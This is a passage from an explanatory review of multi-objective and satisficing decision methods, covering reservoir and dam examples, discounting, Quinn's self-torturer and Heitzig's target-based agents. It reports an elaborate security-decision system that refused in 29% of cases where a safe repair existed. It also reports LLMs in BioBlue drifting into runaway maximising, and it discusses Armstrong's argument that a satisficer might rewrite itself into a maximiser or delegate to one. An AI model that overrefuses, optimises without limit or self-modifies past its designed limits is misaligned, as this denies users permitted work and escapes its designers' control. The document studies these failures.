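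### Effects on several timescales

Some decisions have effects over a day, a month and many years, so neither criterion is enough alone. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give the example of exposure to toxic substances at work. A high dose can injure someone within a day, while smaller doses may do harm only if they continue for a month or for years.

Mertens and colleagues simulated a firm that assigns three employees to three tasks each day. Skilled employees absorb less of the substance. An employee's dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity, plus some random variation, which gives these average daily doses:

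| Employee's skill | Task with toxicity 70 | Task with toxicity 25 | Task with toxicity 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each employee gets a safety score between 0 and 1, and the utility is the sum of the three. The score falls along an S-shaped curve, most steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a 30-day month. Mertens and colleagues trained a different learning program for each way of applying the utility:

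- **Each day separately.** The program mostly kept the employees on the tasks that matched their skill. On such a schedule their average daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, which are all below 25, but the most skilled employee receives about 525 in a month.
- **Average utility of a month.** The program rotated the employees so that all three stayed close to 400, although some daily doses were above 25.
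- **Utility of the average month.** The program rotated the two more skilled employees to keep them below 400 and let the third go above it.
- **All three combined.** The program multiplied the three utilities together. It gave the most toxic task to the least skilled employee even more often, at an average dose of 56 a day.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that the firm needs more employees or better protection, a need that a planner who considered only one timescale might miss. Even the most equal rotation gives each employee an average of about 406 a month, so no schedule can keep all three averages below 400.

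However, the decision to sacrifice one employee comes largely from the utility function. Three employees at exactly 400 score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Keeping two well below 400 and sacrificing the third scores about 1.9, because at very high doses further exposure hardly lowers the third employee's score. A utility equal to the lowest of the three scores would not reward this.

The same arithmetic applies to single months, since monthly doses vary little around their average. The average utility of a month should therefore also be higher under the unequal schedule, so the program that found the equal one may not have found the best schedule by its own criterion. The experiment shows that timescales can conflict, but the differences between the schedules may be partly due to the learning programs. Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and ran each program only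 three times.

### Algorithms that combine the two criteria

Kim and colleagues' method can handle both criteria and mixtures of them. The designer supplies one or more utilities F for a single run and another function G for combining their averages, and the program maximises

G(E[F(total rewards)])

This is the utility of the average if F leaves the totals unchanged, and the average utility if G only adds up its inputs. The program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, so it doesn't have to experiment while it learns.

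In one test, a simulated taxi served two groups of passengers. Under the average utility, the taxi served both groups in every run. Under the utility of the average, it served only one group per run, but which group varied, so the two were served equally only on average across runs. After three trips for the first group, a taxi following the average utility switched to the second group, while one following the utility of the average stayed with the first. Mixed objectives produced some runs of each kind.

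A mixture can also add safety to another goal. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to balance speed against effort within each run. When saving effort was strongly emphasised, the robot adopted a crouched gait and fell in 21.3% of runs. Adding a utility for staying upright reduced falls to 1.7% of runs.

This method would be harder to apply to Mertens and colleagues' problem. A designer could include daily harm as an extra reward and use F and G for the month and the long run. But G must have diminishing returns throughout, so it can't be an S-shaped curve. The program also needs past data covering many combinations of state and running total, and each additional objective makes that data harder to collect.

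### Goals with different discount rates

So far, delay has affected every goal equally. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes someone who chooses between work and play each day and discounts them at different rates. A day of play is worth 0.5 but loses half its value for each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth.

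| Plan | Value today |
| --- | --- |
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But the next day, the four plans have the same values as before, so the person puts off work again. Someone who does this every day ends up following the worst plan in the table.

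Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining the goals can avoid this kind of problem in general. The proof starts from premises like those of Harsanyi's theorem and also assumes that preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that what someone prefers today for tomorrow is what they will prefer tomorrow.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall value is then a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Each goal has its own discount factor, so from today's point of view tomorrow's values have the weights w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. If the weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed and the overall preferences have a single discount factor γ, tomorrow's values must have the weights w₁γ and w₂γ. When w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero, the two pairs of weights can match only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ.

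Multiplying each weight by its own discount factor at every step solves the problem. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the person starts work as planned.

Suppose the reservoir manager uses a discount factor of 0.9 for fish and 0.5 for farms, and at first gives farms four times the weight of fish. The relative weight of fish grows by a factor of 1.8 each season, or about 5.8 over three seasons, so the manager would choose plan A for three seasons and plan C from the fourth season on, without any change of mind. A program can keep track of this with one extra number per goal, or just by counting the steps if the discount factors never change.

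The drawback is that the first day's preferences then decide everything that follows. This may be reasonable for a student planning a week of revision, but much less so for a dam that will serve several generations. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade. In one example, someone gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. If past preferences have no influence, the person plays for five days before settling into that pattern, and this plan is worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. If their influence fades slowly, the person can play for one day, work for fourteen and then settle into the pattern. That plan is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.2.

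The theorem's weak point, like that of Harsanyi's, is the Pareto condition. The theorem also does not apply if one discount rate is correct for all goals, and Pitis leaves open whether one is.

### When a limit on averages looks wrong later

Limits can make a good plan look mistaken halfway through. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example, adapted here to a new dam. The river has an even chance of being unreliable, in which case the fish habitat will fail in 20% of seasons whatever the manager does. If the river is reliable, the manager chooses between a cautious plan that earns $10 a season and a bold plan that earns $20 but lets the habitat fail in 10% of seasons. The law allows an average failure rate of 12.5%, calculated before anyone knows whether the river is reliable.

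The bold plan would bring the average to (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the manager must commit to the cautious one. If the river then proves reliable, the bold plan's failure rate of 10% is below the legal limit, and it earns twice as much. The manager still has to turn it down because of failures that would happen only if the river were unreliable.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) shows that the cautious plan is still optimal if the limit changes along the way. The possibility of an unreliable river has used up part of the allowance, so a manager with a reliable river may accept a failure rate of no more than 5%. Changing the limit makes the mathematics consistent, but Chong and colleagues point out that it can also loosen a limit absurdly. If someone limits their average risk of going broke and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery, the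 limit allows them to squander the winnings, because going broke after such an unlikely event hardly affects the average.

Haviv preferred a limit that applies to every possible course of events. That works for the lottery winner, but it rules out every plan for the dam, because the unreliable river breaks the limit whatever the manager does. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the manager can control. The manager could then choose the bold plan on a reliable river.

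The right answer depends on what the limit is for. If a government builds a hundred such dams and wants to limit the total damage, about fifty of the rivers will be unreliable, and caution on the reliable ones makes up for the damage on the rest. With a single dam, caution on a reliable river has no other dam's damage to offset.

The same feature makes limits on averages hard for learning programs. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tested a simulated space trader who flies to another planet and back. At least 88% of trips must succeed, and the trader should otherwise take as little time as possible. On each leg, the safe route always succeeds and the fast route succeeds 90% of the time. (A third option, teleporting, succeeds only 85% of the time.)

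The best policy is to fly out by the fast route and return by the safe one, which takes 14.5 units of time on average. But a program that evaluates only the return leg picks the fast route for it, because that route's 90% success rate is above the limit. The outward leg then has to be safe, and the trip takes 19.9 units. To find the best policy, the program must also count the trips that failed before reaching the other planet.

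A standard program that tracked its expected running total found the best policy in only 1 of 20 attempts. A version that also recorded the results of trips that never reached the planet found the best policy in 15. Ding and colleagues also tried subtracting a point as soon as a trip failed. With this change, the program found the best policy in all 20 attempts when it made smaller adjustments as it learned. But when they added a stop on the fast outward route and tested the same reward without shrinking the adjustments, the program never found the best policy.

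### The self-torturer

Keeping track of the past doesn't help when someone's comparisons between neighbouring options conflict with their view of the whole sequence. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a person wearing a pain-causing device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week, the wearer may try out different settings, then either stay at the current one or receive $10,000 to move up by one. They can never move back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each step up seems to bring money without adding pain. But at setting 1,000 the pain is unbearable, and the wearer would gladly return the $10 million to be back at 0.

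The wearer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Unlike in a money pump, nobody is exploiting them, and they can see the end of the sequence from the start. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's comment that "most of us are like him in one way or another". Another cigarette or another hour of idleness may make no noticeable difference, but years of them do. A manager who takes slightly more water from the fish each year could be in the same position.

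**Making a plan and keeping to it.** Quinn answered that the wearer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. Someone who decides to stop at 100 would collect $1 million and suffer only mild pain. But on reaching 100, the wearer will still prefer 101, and nothing unexpected will have happened to justify a new plan. Quinn held that someone should still follow a reasonable plan if, when making it, they correctly anticipated everything that has happened since. Keeping to a plan is harder to justify here than with incomplete preferences, because the wearer has to refuse an option they prefer.

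**Denying that every step is an improvement.** If each setting has an overall value v, then

v(1,000) − v(0) = the sum of the changes in value from all 1,000 steps

If the left side is negative, at least one step must make things worse, even if the wearer can't feel it. Suppose the value of stopping at setting n is n − n²/500. The value then rises with each step up to 250 and falls with each step after that, although the fall from 250 to 251 is tiny. A wearer who knew this would stop at 250.

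This reply assumes that the settings have such values, which someone with cyclic preferences seems to deny. The wearer could also say that pain is only what a person feels, so a change nobody can feel can't make it worse. But two settings that feel the same side by side may still differ in how they compare with a third. If the wearer compared settings 250 and 251 with setting 0 many times, they might rate 251 as slightly more painful on average, which would give them a reason to doubt that the step was harmless.

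**Accepting a vague goal.** In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that some goals, such as living without serious pain, have no definite point of completion. No single step up the dial defeats that goal. On this view, the wearer may take any one step, but not so many that the goal fails. A critic can reply that this is only the puzzle of the heap of sand, and gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. The view also doesn't say exactly where to stop, although that may be an advantage if no exact point is correct.

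**Accepting the cycle.** *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) defends the wearer, arguing that it is not irrational to have cyclic preferences or to act on them. A wearer who ends up at setting 1,000 would find this hard to accept, because they could have predicted from the start that they would regret it.

If careful measurement could find the hidden losses, as it might with a fish stock, the best answer seems to be to deny that every step is an improvement. If measurement can't find them, the wearer still has to stop somewhere. They can set an aspiration level for comfort and refuse to go below it, even though a slightly different level would have been just as reasonable.

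## Keeping several targets over time without maximising

Someone who picks a stopping point on Quinn's dial has a target for a whole sequence of choices and needs to know what that target requires at each step. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed algorithms that calculate this for an automated agent. The user names a number that the total should equal on average, and the agent doesn't treat a higher total as better. Unlike Selten's aspiration levels, which rise and fall with success, this target changes along the way only to keep the average at the number the user named.

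A crude way to hit any reachable target on average is to choose at random between maximising and minimising. Suppose a household robot goes out to buy apples, and could bring home 6 by aiming for the most or 0 by aiming for the fewest. To average 2.5, it could aim for the most with probability 5/12 and for the fewest with probability 7/12. But an agent that controlled the global average temperature this way would randomly cause either a runaway greenhouse effect or an ice age. Heitzig and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could use more moderate actions.

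### Carrying one target forward

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Working backwards from the end, the agent computes the lowest and highest average totals it could still collect from each state and after each action.
2. It gives each action its own target. If the current target lies within the action's range, the action's target is the same. Otherwise it is the nearest end of the range.
3. The agent picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
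4. After acting, the agent sets a new target. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

The robot can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time on two trips out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. With a target of 2.5, the first two steps give:

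| Action | Range of average totals | Action's target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm doesn't specify which two actions to mix. If the robot mixes walking with staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6. When it arrives, its target is 3, so it buys one pack. The average is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

If the robot considers the bus and staying at home, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus already has a target of 2.5. That target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, where it can buy between 3 and 6 apples, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. The average over all trips is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

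Without step 4, the robot would go on aiming for 2.5 apples and average only 2, because the closest it can get at the market is 3 and it arrives only two thirds of the time. The higher target makes up for trips on which the bus is late. When the robot does arrive, it buys extra apples because of a failure that didn't happen on this trip, much as the manager with a reliable river had to be cautious because the river might have been unreliable. This makes sense for a household that shops every week, but less for one that shops once.

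The proof that the average equals the target also works backwards. Write L and H for the lowest and highest average totals, and λ for the relative position of the action's target in its range, so that

action's target = (1 − λ) × L(s, a) + λ × H(s, a)

When the trip is over, nothing remains to collect, so the only possible target is 0 and the agent meets it. Suppose the agent meets its target on average from every state it could reach next. L(s, a) is the average, over those states, of the apples gained in this step plus the lowest total from then on. H(s, a) is the same with the highest total. Since every new target has the same relative position λ, this step's gain plus the new target averages out to the action's target. The probabilities in step 3 make the actions' targets average out to the current target, so the agent meets that target on average too. Repeating this argument back to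 the start of the trip shows that the agent meets its starting target on average. The proof requires a finite number of states, no way to return to an earlier state, and a starting target between the lowest and highest totals.

### Targets for several measures

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several measures at once. The target becomes a set of acceptable average totals. A shopper who wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each would accept any result with

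oranges + apples = 10 and cost ≤ 10

The shape of the set specifies all the trade-offs, so the agent never has to combine the measures into one number. The set must be convex, which means that any mixture of acceptable results is also acceptable. A measure can also equal 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, which lets the agent set targets for probabilities. For example, a dam manager could ask for at least a 90% chance of supplying enough water and at most a 1% chance of a flood.

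The reachable averages form an interval when there is one measure, but with several they form a shape that may have many corners. Dima and colleagues approximate this shape from inside by a simplex, which has one more corner than there are measures (a triangle for two, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner of the simplex is the average result of one fixed policy.

In the reservoir example, always choosing A, always choosing C and always choosing D yield (10, 2), (2, 10) and (4, 4) per season, and these three points form a triangle. Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way. Plan B, for instance, equals half of D plus a quarter each of A and C. These weights replace the relative position used in the apple example. After each step, the agent finds the point with the same weights in the next state's triangle. If the manager wants totals of (55, 55) over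 ten seasons and starts with B, the target for the other nine becomes (50, 50). Because this example involves no chance, the new target is just the old one minus the first season's yield. When the target is a larger set, the agent moves the whole set and shrinks it if it doesn't fit.

To choose an action, the agent first picks a free candidate by any rule the designer likes. For each corner, it also picks an action that can pull the average towards that corner. It then chooses among all these actions at random, with probabilities that keep the average within the target and make the free candidate as likely as possible. Suppose the target for a single season is (5, 5). If the free candidate is B, the agent can always choose B. If it is D, the agent can choose D at most half the time, and needs A and C to bring the average up. Designers can use this freedom to make results steadier or to avoid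 harms that nobody listed, which a later section covers.

Dima and colleagues prove that the average totals fall within the target set if the model is correct and the set overlaps the first simplex. The computation needed at each step doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows in proportion to the number of actions. If the target set is itself a simplex, the computation also grows with at most about the fourth power of the number of measures, so doubling the measures could multiply it by about 16.

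They couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable policies for the corners. In simulations, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures. If the attempts landed in random directions around the target, d measures would take 2d + 1 attempts on average, or 21 for ten measures. The simulated environments had only two actions and two possible next states at each step, so the simulations are limited evidence about larger problems.

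### Limits of the guarantee

The outcome depends on how accurate the robot's model is. If the bus arrives in time on only half of its trips, a robot that expects it to do so on two thirds will average about 1.9 apples instead of 2.5.

The guarantee also covers only averages. The robot that mixes walking with staying at home brings back 3 apples on five trips out of six and none on the other. The robot on the bus brings back 0, 3 or 6, and its results vary almost twice as much (a standard deviation of 2.1 against 1.1). A household that eats 21 apples a week and wants 5 in reserve can correct such errors by setting each week's target at 26 minus its current stock. Other errors can't be corrected later, such as a season without enough habitat for the fish.

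Learning the ranges from experience is harder than computing them from a model. A maximising program only has to identify the best action, so it can choose well even if all its estimates are much too low, whereas a program with a target needs accurate estimates. In early experiments by Heitzig's group, learning programs underestimated the reward they could collect, chose the highest-reward actions at first and overshot their targets. With more training, they compensated by avoiding rewards late in each run.

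Subtracting each reward from the target worked better than rescaling, because a program that had overshot could still correct itself. When the upper and lower limits were learned separately, with a million steps of training, rescaling did as well as subtraction in two simple environments, but results were still poor in a third. Dima and colleagues nevertheless consider learning viable for a single measure, based on preliminary experiments.

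### Would a satisficer become a maximiser?

One reason to give an agent an exact target rather than a minimum, even when people wouldn't mind having more, comes from an argument that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made in 2011. An agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to be at least nine could stop once it was 90% sure of having made ten. But if it can rewrite its own program, it could also become a maximiser, which always takes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips. It would then expect at least as many as before. Unless the change takes a lot of resources, or others punish maximisers, becoming a maximiser meets the target, and the agent has no reason not to do it.

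One reply is that the agent has no reason to build a maximiser either. A satisficer takes the first acceptable plan it finds, and an ordinary plan for making ten paperclips is also good enough. This is only partly reassuring, because "build something that makes as many as possible" is a short plan that works for almost any goal, so a capable agent might find it early.

With several goals, the agent would also have to become the right kind of maximiser. If the levels are (4, 4), a program that maximises the sum of the scores picks A or C and fails to meet both levels, while one that maximises the lower score picks B and meets them. Armstrong's argument therefore still works, but only for maximisers whose measure ranks highest an option that meets every level.

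An exact target stops an agent from maximising all the time. A robot that wants an average of at least 2.5 apples can buy as many as possible, but if the average has to be exactly 2.5, buying 6 every time fails. The robot could still maximise some of the time, because the crude coin toss between the most and the fewest apples also averages 2.5. Heitzig and colleagues therefore also rely on the procedure itself, which they want designers to write into the agent rather than let it emerge from training. Even this wouldn't stop the agent from getting another program to do the maximising, a problem they leave open.

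Dima and colleagues describe a case in between. An agent that requires a minimum total starts with a target interval from that minimum to the highest reachable total. As the interval shrinks to fit later steps, its upper end can fall below the highest total still available. From then on, maximising would overshoot the target, even though the agent began as an ordinary satisficer.

### Working on whatever is worst off

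In 1975 the economists Roy Radner and Michael Rothschild studied a much simpler rule, which needs no model of the future. A manager looks after several activities. Each improves on average while the manager works on it, declines on average otherwise, and fails if its level reaches zero. Under the rule, which they called "putting out fires", the manager always works on the activity that currently has the lowest level.

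Suppose activity i gains gᵢ per season with attention and loses lᵢ without it. To hold it steady, the manager has to spend a share lᵢ/(gᵢ + lᵢ) of the time on it. If these shares add up to less than 1, the rule gives all the activities a chance of surviving indefinitely, and their levels rise at the same long-run rate.

For example, farms might gain 3 a season with attention and lose 1 without it, while fish gain 1 or lose 1. Farms then need 1/4 of the manager's time to hold steady and fish need 1/2, which leaves 1/4 spare. A manager who puts out fires spends a third of the time on farms and two thirds on fish, and both levels rise by 1/3 a season. The manager doesn't need to know any of these rates, only which level is lower. Someone who maximised the sum of the levels would work only on farms, because the sum then rises by 2 a season instead of 2/3, and the fish would die out.

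Survival isn't certain even then, since a run of bad luck can end an activity before the levels have risen. Like maximin, the rule also needs a common scale for comparing how badly off fish and farms are. And it works badly when there is too much to do. If the manager adds hydropower, which also gains 1 or loses 1, the shares add up to 1.25 and all three activities decline together by 0.2 a season. Giving up hydropower at the start would save the other two, but a manager who follows the rule never gives up an activity.

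Radner and Rothschild also considered the opposite rule, which is to work on whichever activity is doing best. That activity soon gets all the attention, and the others fail.

### Language models with several needs to balance

Some language models have drifted into something like this opposite rule. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. At each step, the model read the instructions, the full history and a separate score for each goal, and replied with one or two whole numbers. The tasks were:

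- **One bounded need.** Keep a level close to a target while it drifts at random.
- **Two bounded needs.** Do the same for two independent levels. Too much is as bad as too little, and the only way to lower a level is to wait.
- **Two growing totals.** Divide up to ten units per step between two totals. Each further unit is worth less than the one before, and there is a penalty for imbalance.
- **A renewable resource.** Harvest from a stock that grows back faster when more of it remains.

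Both models mostly succeeded with one need. With two needs or two totals, they often began well but then increased one without limit.

In one run with two totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku started from 110 and 120, so it was right to favour the first total initially. Over four steps it gave that total 5, 6, 7 and then 8 units, which brought the totals to 149 and 151. But it then raised the amount to 9 and 10, and from the eleventh step it gave the second total nothing. The run ended at 1,076 and 154. Under the task's formulas, the last ten units earned about 0.9 points, while the penalty for the imbalance was 460.

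GPT-4o mini did something similar with two bounded needs. In one run, it raised its dose for the second need by 5 at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 per step. The level of that need should have stayed near 100 but ended up almost 11,000 too high, although the model kept the other need close to its target. In another run, it did well for about 40 steps before the second level began to climb.

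Failures were milder with the renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the stock to recover well. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then, in one run, repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4, although it could have taken 5 every time and kept the stock full.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose write that some runs succeeded to the end and that many went well for tens of steps, but they don't report failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that they prefer to read individual runs because failures start at different times and affect different goals, so averages hide them. That is a good reason not to average the scores, but the failed runs could still be counted.

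The causes are also uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may copy their own recent answers, fall back on maximising when unsure, or have picked up the behaviour from training that combined goals in a weighted sum. Copying seems to fit these runs best. A program that maximised the sum of the scores it was shown would have changed its behaviour, because the penalties were hundreds of times larger than the gains. In the Claude run, the model kept making a sensible correction after it was no longer needed. The models didn't need the history to do the tasks, so repeating the tasks without it would help to test whether copying is the cause.

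Telling the models to balance the two totals improved their results but didn't prevent every failure. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini went from an even split to giving everything to the second total within six steps, even though that total was ahead from the start.

Both models date from 2024, and Pihlakas and colleagues report no results for newer ones, so these tests are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers point to similar breakdowns in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course, and these rarely recovered.

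The task with two totals has a simple solution. Giving the first total ten units at the start and then splitting each later ten evenly between the two keeps the totals equal throughout. When a designer knows the targets in advance, a few lines of code can do the balancing, and the language model can be used for other work.

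## Weights that are uncertain or change

Managers are rarely sure how much weight to give each goal. Their answers to an analyst's trade-off questions contain errors, and they may have to commit to a plan before they know whose priorities will count. How much this uncertainty matters depends mainly on whether the goals conflict.

### When equal weights are good enough

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used entrance test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college to predict how well psychology students would do in graduate school at the University of Oregon. Faculty members had rated 111 students on a five-point scale. Weights fitted to half the students produced predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the others, where 1 would be a perfect match. Equal weights produced a correlation of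 0.48. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated 0.19 with the ratings, though Dawes could check these for only 23 students.

Equal weights aren't estimated from data, so they avoid the chance patterns that can distort fitted weights. Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal ones. In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he reviewed situations in which even random weights did better than human judges, as long as each weight had the right sign.

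Dawes thinks this is because experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells another example, in which the formula was how often a couple had sex minus how often they argued. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples, and Dawes adds that it was negative for all 12 unhappy ones.

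### Why conflicting goals are different

Choosing a plan is a different problem from predicting a grade. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, worked out when equal weights are a good substitute for the true ones. Suppose there are two goals, with scores scaled to have the same spread. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores and w is the true weight on one goal, the correlation between the true totals and the equally weighted totals is

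√[(1 + r) / (2 − 4w(1 − w)(1 − r))]

| Correlation between the goals | True weights of 3 to 1 | Only one goal matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| −0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| −0.93 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The last column shows the worst case for each row. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth derived this lower bound in 1975. Because the bound is high when the goals are positively correlated, they concluded that estimating weights is often not worth the effort in prediction problems.

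If options that are good on one goal tend to be good on the other, their ranking is much the same under almost any weights. If a gain on one goal usually means a loss on the other, the equally weighted total hardly varies between options, and the ranking depends on small differences in that total.

McClelland argues that real decisions are usually of the second kind. Any admissions committee will take an applicant with excellent grades and test scores over one with poor grades and scores. The hard cases are applicants who are strong on one and weak on the other. With two goals and no ties, undominated options rank in exactly opposite orders on the two goals. McClelland estimates that the correlation between options' scores on the two goals typically lies between −0.7 and −1. It was −0.87 for price and quality among eight undominated cars, and is about −0.96 for plans A, B and C.

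Dawes also discusses using equal weights to choose ammunition for the Denver police, an example that is awkward for him. Among the bullets considered, stopping power and low risk of serious injury had a correlation of −0.98. McClelland calculates that, with a correlation of −0.93, using only the more important goal tracks the true totals better than equal weights do once that goal's weight exceeds 0.58.

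However, a low correlation doesn't always mean a large loss. With a farm weight of w, the totals of A and C differ by 16w − 8. If the true weight is 0.55, a manager who wrongly picks C loses only 0.8 points. At 0.75, the same mistake loses 4 points out of a possible 8. The manager therefore needs to know only whether the weight is above or below 0.5, and even that hardly matters if the weight is very close to 0.5.

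### Acting before the weights are known

An analyst who doesn't know the weights can calculate the share of possible weights for which each plan comes first. Risto Lahdelma and colleagues built a method on this idea in 1998, called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. If every farm weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the results for the reservoir are:

| Plan | Comes first | Comes second |
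| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 12.5% |
| B | 0% | 75% |
| C | 50% | 12.5% |
| D | 0% | 0% |

No weight makes B the best plan, but it is the runner-up for three quarters of the weights, and it limits the loss from a wrong guess about the weight. With B, the manager falls at most 5 points short of the best plan for the true weight, compared with up to 8 points for A or C. Someone who wants the smallest worst-case regret should therefore choose B, even though looking only at first places would rule it out along with D.

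The shares also depend on the type of utility function and the units of the scores. Under the Chebyshev rule described earlier, B comes first for about 23% of weights. Doubling every fish score reduces A's share under weighted sums from a half to a third, because treating every weight as equally likely is a different assumption on the new scale.

The alternative is to prepare a plan for every possible set of weights and pick one when the weights become known. Hayes and colleagues note that their commuter could then switch plans on the day of an important meeting. They also recommend giving wind farm operators a range of control strategies, from those that produce the most power to those that cause the least wear on the turbines.

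In the reservoir example, if every weight is equally likely, committing to either A or C now yields 6 points on average, while waiting to learn the weight and then choosing yields 8. The manager should therefore be willing to give up as many as 2 points to prepare both plans.

This method also loses B if the designer prepares only for weighted sums. To keep B available, the designer has to prepare for a wider class of utility functions or store the whole frontier.

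Changing plans may itself lower the score, say by 1 point. A manager running C should then switch to A only if the farm weight is above about 0.56, and one running A should switch to C only if it is below about 0.44. Between those values, each should keep the current plan, so two managers with the same priorities can rightly run different plans.

### Learning from people with different priorities

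Suppose nobody states the weights, and a program learns from past decisions instead. Half the managers in its records put farms first and chose A, and the other half put fish first and chose C. The records don't say which managers had which priorities. If the program must give the probability p that A is the right choice, and its penalty is the squared error, its average penalty is

½(1 − p)² + ½p²

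This is smallest at p = 0.5. Hegelich and colleagues prove more generally that the best possible prediction is the average over the hidden priorities. More data doesn't help, because the records don't include those priorities.

Plan A is clearly right for half of the past managers and clearly wrong for the rest. The 50% prediction describes them accurately, but is easy to misread as doubt about whether A is a good plan. If 70% of past managers had put farms first, a program that always picked the most likely answer would recommend A every time, including to managers who cared most about fish.

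The remedy is to tell the program which priorities apply. Hegelich and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on computer security decisions, such as whether to disconnect a suspicious machine or keep it serving customers. One was to write the priorities into the prompt. The other was their own system, which estimates how each action scores on four goals and then applies Selten's rules for raising and lowering aspiration levels. The system also sets a minimum level for each goal, and if every available action falls below a minimum, it rejects them all. For example, when the only options were deleting a live database and cracking an administrator's password, it rejected both.

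All the versions below used the same small language model and the same number of training steps. Each of them could refuse to act.

| Version | Test set fixed before training (200 cases) | Second test set (352 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not told the priorities | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Priorities in the prompt | 85.5% | 78.1% |
| Hegelich and colleagues' system | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Some cases came in pairs that differed only in the priorities or minimum levels. The version that wasn't given the priorities or minimum levels never got both cases in a pair right, which was inevitable because it received the same text for both.

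The other two, the prompted version and the more elaborate system, are close. When the priorities changed, the prompted version got 20 of 30 pairs right on the first test set, against 15 for the elaborate system. On the second set, the elaborate system got 47 of 48 right, against 35 for the prompted version. The elaborate system also did better when the minimum levels changed. But it was too cautious, refusing to act in 29% of the second set's cases where a safe repair was available, compared with 15% for the prompted version.

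Two details further weaken the case for the elaborate system. It scored 81.5% after its designers fixed an error that had mixed up the order of the goals, but the same model had scored 51.5% before the fix. The second set's 48 pairs with changed minimum levels also came from only four scenarios. The system got every pair right in two scenarios and every pair wrong in the other two, so the result rests on far fewer than 48 independent tests.

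Most of the improvement therefore came from stating the priorities at all. One clear advantage of the elaborate system, though, is that its factual estimates stay the same when the priorities change. If it makes a bad choice, an auditor can check whether the estimates or the priorities caused it.

### When dividing choices in proportion is best

A program that picks A half the time and C half the time, to match its records, is usually making a mistake. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an exception, in which many copies of an agent must each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the rest, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

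A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, they all die out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share p chooses the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.8. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, but the population grows as fast as it can. The result depends on all the copies facing the same conditions at once and on failure being fatal. A manager with one dam and a bad season that isn't fatal has no such reason to divide choices this way.

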